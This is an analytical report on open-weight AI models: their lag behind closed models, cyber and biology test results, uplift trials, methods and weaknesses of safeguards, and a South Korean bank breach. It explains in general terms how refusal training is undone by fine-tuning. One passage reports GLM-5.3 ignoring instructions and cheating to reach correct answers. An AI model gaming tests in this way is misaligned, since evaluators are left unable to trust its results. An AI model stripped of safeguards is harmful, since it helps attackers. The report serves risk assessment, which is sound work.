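| May | Epoch AI | The best since January | General index | 4 months behind on average |
| July | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Software, science, mathematics, hacking puzzles | Close to GLM-5.2, except on hacking puzzles, where it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 39% |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | The same, plus building exploits | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
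| July | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 5 months behind; more than 7 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months behind; just under 7 |
| July | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Building exploits; one simulated network | Ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the best closed models |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months behind |
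| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days behind at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General index | 175 days behind at release, 177 days on 3 December |

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, so open models had gained ground on its tests by July. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In June, a founder of a hosting company extended the recent trend on one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had also looked at 18 separate benchmarks, where the lag stayed at about five months.

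### Why the estimates differ

The gap depends heavily on the subject of the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V4-Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on a general index. In cyber tests on AISI's simulated networks, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind and GLM-5.2 just under seven. The cyber figures, which are mostly longer, are the better guide to how soon criminals will have a certain hacking ability.

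Open models also look closer to the frontier on easy tests. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and the three closed models in the comparison all scored at least 95%, so the tests barely separated them. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 61% and Claude Mythos Preview 80%. SemiAnalysis tries to allow for changes in difficulty by scoring models against the best result of their era, which it sets at 100.

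PortBench is also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although it was probably the strongest open model for software and cyber tasks. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern more widely, with open models trailing closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones.

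Part of that difference may come from how the testers ran the models. People with private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own API to keep their questions secret, and instead use another host that promises not to store the questions. If that host has set the model up badly, the model scores worse than it should. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them on servers it rented. It then reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that its set-up worked.

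The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected users. Counting from that announcement gives a longer lag than counting from the first public model of equal strength.

### A simulated attack on a company

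AISI's test "The Last Ones" resembles a real break-in more closely than short puzzles do. It uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with weaknesses that form a 32-step attack path. The model starts with access to the network and has to find and carry out the rest of the attack by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The steps of the attack follow in order. In an ordinary break-in, one step might be finding a password on one machine, and the next using it to enter another. A model's score is how far it gets within 100 million tokens. AISI ran each model ten times in its July comparison.

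AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can retry cheaply doesn't need a high success rate. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. According to AISI, an attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. However, V4-Pro got less far than the other two.

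"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, repeated failures would give defenders more chances to notice the attack. The test's designers also made sure that there was a way through, which a real attacker can't count on. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test doesn't show whether K3 could break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

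The test may also underestimate what a model could do with a skilled person's help. AISI can't tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, a human attacker could do the planning and leave the technical work to the model.

The two institutes also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and it was much further behind. An exploit is a program that uses a security flaw to attack a system. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it. It earns partial credit for intermediate results, such as crashing V8.

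K3 scored 32% on this test and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved the most serious result in the test, which is running code of its own choice on the target machine. The best closed models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, so a model can trail by a short time overall and still completely lack one dangerous ability.

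### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In mid-August 2026, about a month after K3's weights were released, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, an open model much better than K3 at building exploits. Z.AI had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company considered it so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

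In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 came very close to the best closed models. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, only those two scored higher among the models Z.AI tested. A lag estimated from CyberGym alone would have been close to zero, while Barry's October estimate, from a broader cyber index, was 6 to 7 months. Z.AI had trained the model for this kind of work, which may well have given it real skill but makes a single benchmark a poor guide to its overall hacking ability.

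After Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, outsiders could test the model themselves. On 17 September, CAISI ranked it first among open models for cyber tasks. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar, and those defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

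Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself. Summarising the result in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) wrote that the model nearly matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards made criminals significantly more capable of hacking, but accepted that defenders could also benefit.

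Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but organisations without a competing model also found GLM-5.3 strong. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and got some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026), so anyone who checks only the final answers in such a test will overestimate the model's skill.

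In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. Such fixes can become public before users receive the updated browser, and they can show an attacker where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 succeeded for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. This test comes closer than CyberGym to something a criminal could use, because many people would still be running the vulnerable version.

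GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that it has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 GB, which is half the memory of a standard server with eight H100 GPUs. K3 needs 32 H100s. Large hosts also need an agreement to run K3, but the MIT licence requires none for GLM-5.3. The cost of running the largest open model therefore did little to limit access to this hacking ability, because a model about a ninth the size was better at hacking.

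Z.AI presented the release as an alternative to Mythos's restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need strong defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. One commentator they quoted saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing risk.

### What "existing models" now includes

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar open models arrive. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, defenders had less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

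Because the lag is so short, the models that "existing models" refers to also keep changing. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Someone arguing then that existing open models were too weak for a serious cyberattack could cite results like these. By the end of July 2026, people could download a model that had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and a month later they could download one that built working exploits.

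Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December. If developers keep publishing their weights and the lag stays between two and seven months, an open model should match it in the first half of 2027. A law that exempts existing models would exempt that model too if it took effect in autumn 2027. A claim that existing models are harmless therefore needs a date, and new tests when a stronger model comes out.

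The lag can also make open models look less useful to criminals than they are. When AISI and CAISI compared American models with K3, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. A weaker open model that attempts every step of an attack may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one that refuses, so an open model can add to the risk even while it trails the best models.

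Test scores don't measure harm. To do damage with GLM-5.3, someone has to want to attack, find a target with a suitable flaw, and get past its defences. The tests make it hard to argue that open models are too weak for cyberattacks, but they don't estimate how many attacks will succeed or what those attacks will cost.

Far fewer tests cover biology, the danger that most worries Amodei. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its test measured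 how readily the model answered, not its accuracy.

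## Experiments on novices' use of AI and on the safeguards of open models

CAISI's biology test recorded how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not what a person could have done with the answers. Researchers study that by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their results on the same tasks. They call the difference uplift.

With open models, the durability of the safeguards also matters. Researchers test it by trying to undo the safeguards and recording how much work that takes.

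### Beginners in a laboratory

In two of the first uplift studies in biology, both from 2024, the American research institute RAND and OpenAI each set participants planning and research tasks related to biological attacks. Some participants had a language model and others had only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant advantage for the people with a model, but neither tested laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive or measuring out a millionth of a litre of liquid.

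Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how AI assistance affected novices' performance in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people came to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and 76 to work without.

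The AI group could use the best public models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial resembled the use of an open model in that respect, since anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave such filters out. The other group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked its access to language models. Neither group could ask another person for help.

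Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody could carry dangerous material from one to the next. They told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

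The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who kept up attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

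The P-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the AI group if the models made no difference. Only the last row has a P-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. That result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and the row leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

### What the trial could have detected

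Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial provides little information about the size of the effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

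The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They devised this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. AI also seems to have helped people get further through the tasks. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

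The trial makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it leaves room for a moderate one and provides almost no evidence about small ones. In the earlier pandemic example, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in the chance of success was enough to produce a large expected harm. By the standard formula, with the error rates the researchers chose for their plan, detecting such a rise from a starting point of 6.6% would take about a million people in each group, while detecting a doubling would take about 350 per group. Nobody will run a laboratory trial with two million beginners, so an experiment of this kind can't rule out the small effects that matter to someone worried about rare, enormous disasters.

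The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or join the steps into one continuous procedure. A model might help beginners with those tasks, or they might fail at them with or without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the work and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

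### Why good answers did not produce more viruses

The small effect surprised many people because models do very well on written biology tests. The records of what participants typed suggest some reasons. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, mistakes a trained biologist might have noticed. Participants with AI sent in their first request for DNA materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

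Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more confident it would have helped.

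Studies in which participants produce a document have found larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic had participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In such a study the model can write much of the answer, and the participant only has to recognise a good one and hand it in. Nobody tests whether the plan would work. In the Cambridge laboratory, beginners had to carry out the model's advice themselves, and a single contaminated dish could ruin a week's work.

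The two results are therefore compatible. AI may already help a beginner a lot with planning and much less with practical work, and the size of the danger depends on which of the two limits that person. A skilled technician who lacks a plan might gain more than any participant in the trial. The trial excluded such people, so it provides no evidence about them.

### Later models

A trial in the summer of 2025 tested the models available then. The strongest open models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months on general tests, so in December 2026 a beginner with access to a host can probably use a better open model than any model in the trial. People who have spent another year working with AI may also be better at getting help from it than the trial's participants, who had four hours of training.

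Newer tools could help reduce the errors in DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a specialised system that makes far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or to estimate what people could do with software built around a model to guide them or run laboratory equipment.

Developers have also become less confident that their models won't help people with more resources. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The Cambridge results came out the same month. The two don't conflict, because a state programme employs trained scientists, but a headline about either could easily mislead a reader about the other.

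There is good evidence that mid-2025 models give beginners little help in the laboratory, but until someone publishes a trial with current models, extending that claim to the models people can download now requires extrapolation. A new trial would settle more than any argument based on the old one.

### How long refusals last

Refusal training mostly changes what a model will write and leaves the information stored in its weights intact, so a short round of fine-tuning can undo the training.

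Researchers measure the effort of undoing a model's safeguards in training steps. In each step, a training program shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, dozens of steps have been enough to undo the best current methods of refusal training and of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a finished model forget something. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost more.

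People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless examples makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes may make it less safe in other ways and never notice.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that an attacker could make, and OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. To estimate the worst that anyone could do with the weights, its researchers acted as an attacker with plenty of skill and computing power. They trained one version of the larger model, which could search the web, to be as good as possible at biology tasks related to creating a biological threat, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

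The researchers then compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with closed and open models. The most important comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" level of danger in both subjects. The altered versions did worse than o3 overall, and OpenAI concluded that they were below that level too.

On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, scored about the same as gpt-oss. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But models helped beginners little in the Cambridge laboratory, so a near-expert score on this kind of written test is a poor guide to what a beginner will achieve with a model's help.

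According to Zhang's summary, the study concluded that the release "could add new biorisk capabilities". OpenAI itself concluded, more mildly, that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not advance it substantially.

The "worst case" in the study's title is only the worst result that OpenAI's team achieved with 2025 methods, and later attackers may have better ones. OpenAI also set the threshold for "high" itself. The study tested models working alone, without the people who would have to use them.

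Still, OpenAI was right to test its model after fine-tuning it for harm, and few other developers have done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, identified no other leading open model whose developer had reported doing this before release. Most developers' technical reports describe tests of the model only as published. Those tests may reward shallow safeguards that work at release but can be removed within hours.

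### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse a question leaves the answer in the model, where an attacker can recover it. Some researchers therefore try to prevent the model from learning the answer at all. Before training, they remove texts that their filters flag as dangerous, such as papers on how to make a virus more harmful. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

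In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering a model's training data makes it harder to teach the model dangerous knowledge later. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove texts about biological threats, and then fine-tuned them on such texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning and did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. Outside teams have generally needed no more than several hundred steps to defeat protections added after training.

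The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A simple filter checked every text, and a slower one checked only the suspicious ones. But the filtering also removed many harmless documents, which matters more to a company selling a general model than to a research team. O'Brien also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems*, the source of much of this assessment, though that paper openly describes the method's failures.

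Filtering can fail when someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or a scientific paper containing the answer, it could answer questions about biological threats well. Many models now search the web as they work, so a person could let a filtered model look up what it never learned. It might search less well than a model that knows the subject, as a layperson searches less well than a biologist, but no one had tested this directly in large models when the paper came out.

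Filtering also depends on the kind of ability a developer wants to remove:

- It seems to work best on a whole field of science, where most of the relevant texts are easy to recognise.
- It has worked poorly on narrow scientific topics, and on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.
- Hacking is especially awkward, because the skills needed to attack a program overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

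Even in biology, whether filtering works depends on how it is done. In its study, OpenAI found that the filtering it tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. This result is hard to compare with that of *Deep Ignorance* because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. Larger models also learn more from each example, so they may learn more than a small model would from a few texts that the filter misses. A developer may only discover that the filter failed at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

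It is also unclear whether a capable enough model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Models can combine information scattered across their training texts, and no existing theory predicts which abilities will emerge from a given collection of texts. Finding out whether a model has dangerous knowledge therefore requires testing the model, because inspecting its training texts isn't enough.

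### Making a model resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training is applied to a model that may already contain dangerous knowledge. The developer simulates attacks during training, using a program that fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measures how quickly its safeguards fail, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will take longer. Other methods disrupt the model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects, so that later training has less to build on.

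Papers that introduce methods for making safeguards resist tampering often report that the protected models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Other teams then try different attacks and break the safeguards much more easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best result under outside testing was resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The results probably differ because these methods train a model against a narrow set of attacks, while an attacker can choose any other. Changing the pace of the fine-tuning or the examples can be enough to defeat the safeguards, and most tests have not included ways of altering a model without fine-tuning.

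Safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Developers who compete on quality therefore have little reason to use them, especially if a rival releases a model without these flaws at about the same time.

A stranger proposal is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who removed the refusals would get confident, wrong instructions. This is difficult because facts depend on one another. A model trained on one false claim about chemistry may infer others from it, or may give the right answer to a rephrased question because the claim contradicts the rest of its training. Researchers have not yet made such changes reliable.

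These defences can be useful without being perfect. If removing a safeguard took six months and a million dollars, most people would give up, but removing present safeguards takes far less time and money.

### Separating the dangerous parts

Another idea is to choose before training which of the model's weights will hold dangerous knowledge. Anthropic and the American technology company AE Studio worked on this in 2026. During training, texts on a dangerous subject mainly change one set of weights, and ordinary texts change the rest. The developer can later delete the first set, in the hope of removing the model's knowledge of the subject without retraining the whole model.

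Deleting weights is more flexible than filtering training data. A developer could train one model, keep the complete version on its own servers for approved biologists, and publish a version without the weights for biology. With filtering, producing both versions would require two expensive training runs. Deletion is also harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, since the published files no longer contain the deleted weights.

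But the method works only to the extent that the knowledge stays in the part of the model meant to hold it. Deleting that part won't remove what the rest of the model has learned about the subject from ordinary texts. The more a dangerous skill overlaps with useful ones, the harder it is to separate them, so hacking would again be a difficult case. Like a model trained on filtered data, a model that has lost a subject can still use text about it supplied in a prompt. An attacker can also fine-tune it on the missing material, so the method should be judged by how much more effort this takes than restoring an ability that a developer has merely suppressed.

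A developer can instead keep part of the model permanently, which researchers call split deployment. Users run some layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. Because users can't run the whole model alone, the developer can still watch for abuse or switch the model off. Split deployment could serve as a trial period before an ordinary open release. The model runs more slowly, though, because the machines must exchange messages for every token. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the developer's layers if they are a small part of the model.

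### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI reported a rare attempt to reduce a dangerous ability, hacking, in a leading open model before release. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, gives the fullest account of what the company did.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during this extra training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general texts used midway through training and to security tasks among those the model practised on. For the version it meant to publish, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

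Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the removal, using a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target with the software's normal defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

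| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The extra training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and about five-sixths of that improvement remained after the removal. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as the model it replaced, though someone who saw only the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) might think it was a weaker hacking tool.

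There are at least two explanations for the small effect. One is that programming and hacking overlap, so a model could learn to attack software from ordinary programming tasks. Another is that Moonshot started filtering late. It built K3.1 Pro on K3 without repeating K3's earlier training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the texts from the beginning. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and a developer would want to know that when choosing where to spend money on filtering.

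Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It doesn't want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check code that nobody has reviewed for years. It has a reasonable case that the release added little to what was already available, but judging releases relative to existing models allows the total danger to keep rising.

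The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. No open model had reached that level before. Neither Kimi nor Mythos could complete the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same, while the hacking ability that anyone can download had increased.

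This supports Moonshot's statement that its model was some months behind the best closed ones. It doesn't confirm that removing the data made a difference, because that would require testing the version Moonshot kept. Moonshot could answer that question by letting an outside institute test both versions. Its published comparison also covers only the model as released. A criminal who wants a better hacking tool could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of security material that Moonshot removed, so the model's score after such fine-tuning would be more informative.

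### Ability without safeguards

The safeguard experiments suggest that a developer should assume someone will soon use its open model without refusals. The uplift trials measure what people can do with roughly that kind of model. Together, they imply that the safety of open models in mid-2025 depended much less on their safeguards than on how little even an unfiltered model helped beginners and how hard laboratory work is. If models get better at helping, the safeguards tested so far would not offset the added risk.

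Nobody can recall published weights, so an uplift trial is most useful to an open developer before release. The trial should use a version of the model that a skilled team has modified for harmful use. OpenAI built such a version of gpt-oss but did not test it with beginners in a laboratory. The Cambridge trial included beginners but used closed models.

Combining the two would be slow. The Cambridge trial took eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months later. Open models have lately reached each new level of ability two to seven months after closed ones, so the results of a trial of the best closed model might not be published until open models of similar strength were already public. Shorter trials on single steps, such as growing cells or choosing the right DNA, would produce quicker but rougher results. They would also need fewer participants, since more people succeed at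 one step than at a whole sequence.

Hacking needs its own experiments because the small effect found in the laboratory gives no reason to expect a small effect in hacking. In biology, a beginner has to carry out the model's advice, and the difficulty of the work protects the public. A model that attacks a computer network can carry out the steps itself, and K3.1 Pro's results came from tests in which no human had to learn anything. A useful trial would have beginners attack a realistic, defended network, and compare those given an altered open model with those given only ordinary hacking tools.

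For biology, the safeguard with the best experimental support is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, at least for models that can't look it up. For hacking, only one leading developer has published a comparison, and its model kept most of its hacking ability when security data was removed. A developer who finds that a model intended for open release is too good at hacking may have no dependable way to fix it. The developer would then have to choose between releasing the model as it is, delaying release while defenders prepare, and keeping the weights private.

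## Recorded attacks and defences that used open models

Incident reports describe what some people have done with open models, unlike tests and trials, which measure what people could do. How much an open model mattered in a real case depends partly on whether the people involved could have done the same thing with a closed model, an older open model, or no model at all.

### The South Korean bank breaches

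News of the breaches emerged on 30 September 2026. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, writes that seven South Korean financial firms had reported leaks of customers' data by 5 October. They were the large banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, as well as Busan Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and the lender Hyundai Capital. Two other banks detected attempted break-ins but no leaks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that at least 68,000 people were affected in total.

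About 40,000 of those people were customers of Yegaram and 25,000 of Shinhan. KB Kookmin lost data on 119 customers and Hana on 89. The attacker took names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, among other details. Regulators saw no sign that anyone could use the data directly to make payments, but a caller who knows a person's income and loan limit can run a more convincing scam.

President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation on 4 October. Police formally opened theirs on 6 October with 28 investigators and had 43 by 9 October, according to Jhoo's *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (2026). The main evidence about the attacker's tools comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security firm CrowdStrike published on 7 October.

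The attacker used ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program made by a Chinese engineer. Penetration testers attack a company's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The program can then scan a target for weaknesses, adjust its approach to what it finds, and move on to the next target.

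This attacker mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GLM-5.3 is an open model that had been available to download for about a month, and Grok 4.6 is closed.

It is unclear whether the attacker used any of Anthropic's own models, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that nobody has said which model the attacker's other sessions used. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, but the answer may have come from GLM-5.3 or Grok.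 Anthropic did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

The attacker avoided the banks' core networks. They entered one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and another through a system that lets employees work from their phones. They probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches, an old technique that needs no language model.

Nobody has publicly established who the attacker is. CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the person speaks Chinese and wants money. It inferred the language from the attacker's use of ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are stronger evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX. In one session the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but Lee (2026) notes in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the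 attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Police had not ruled out an organised group.

### Whether a host could have stopped the attack

According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike's researchers think the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells API access. The attacker therefore probably did not run the main model privately. Such a reseller uses its own account to pass customers' requests to a host, so the host sees the text of a request but not which customer sent it.

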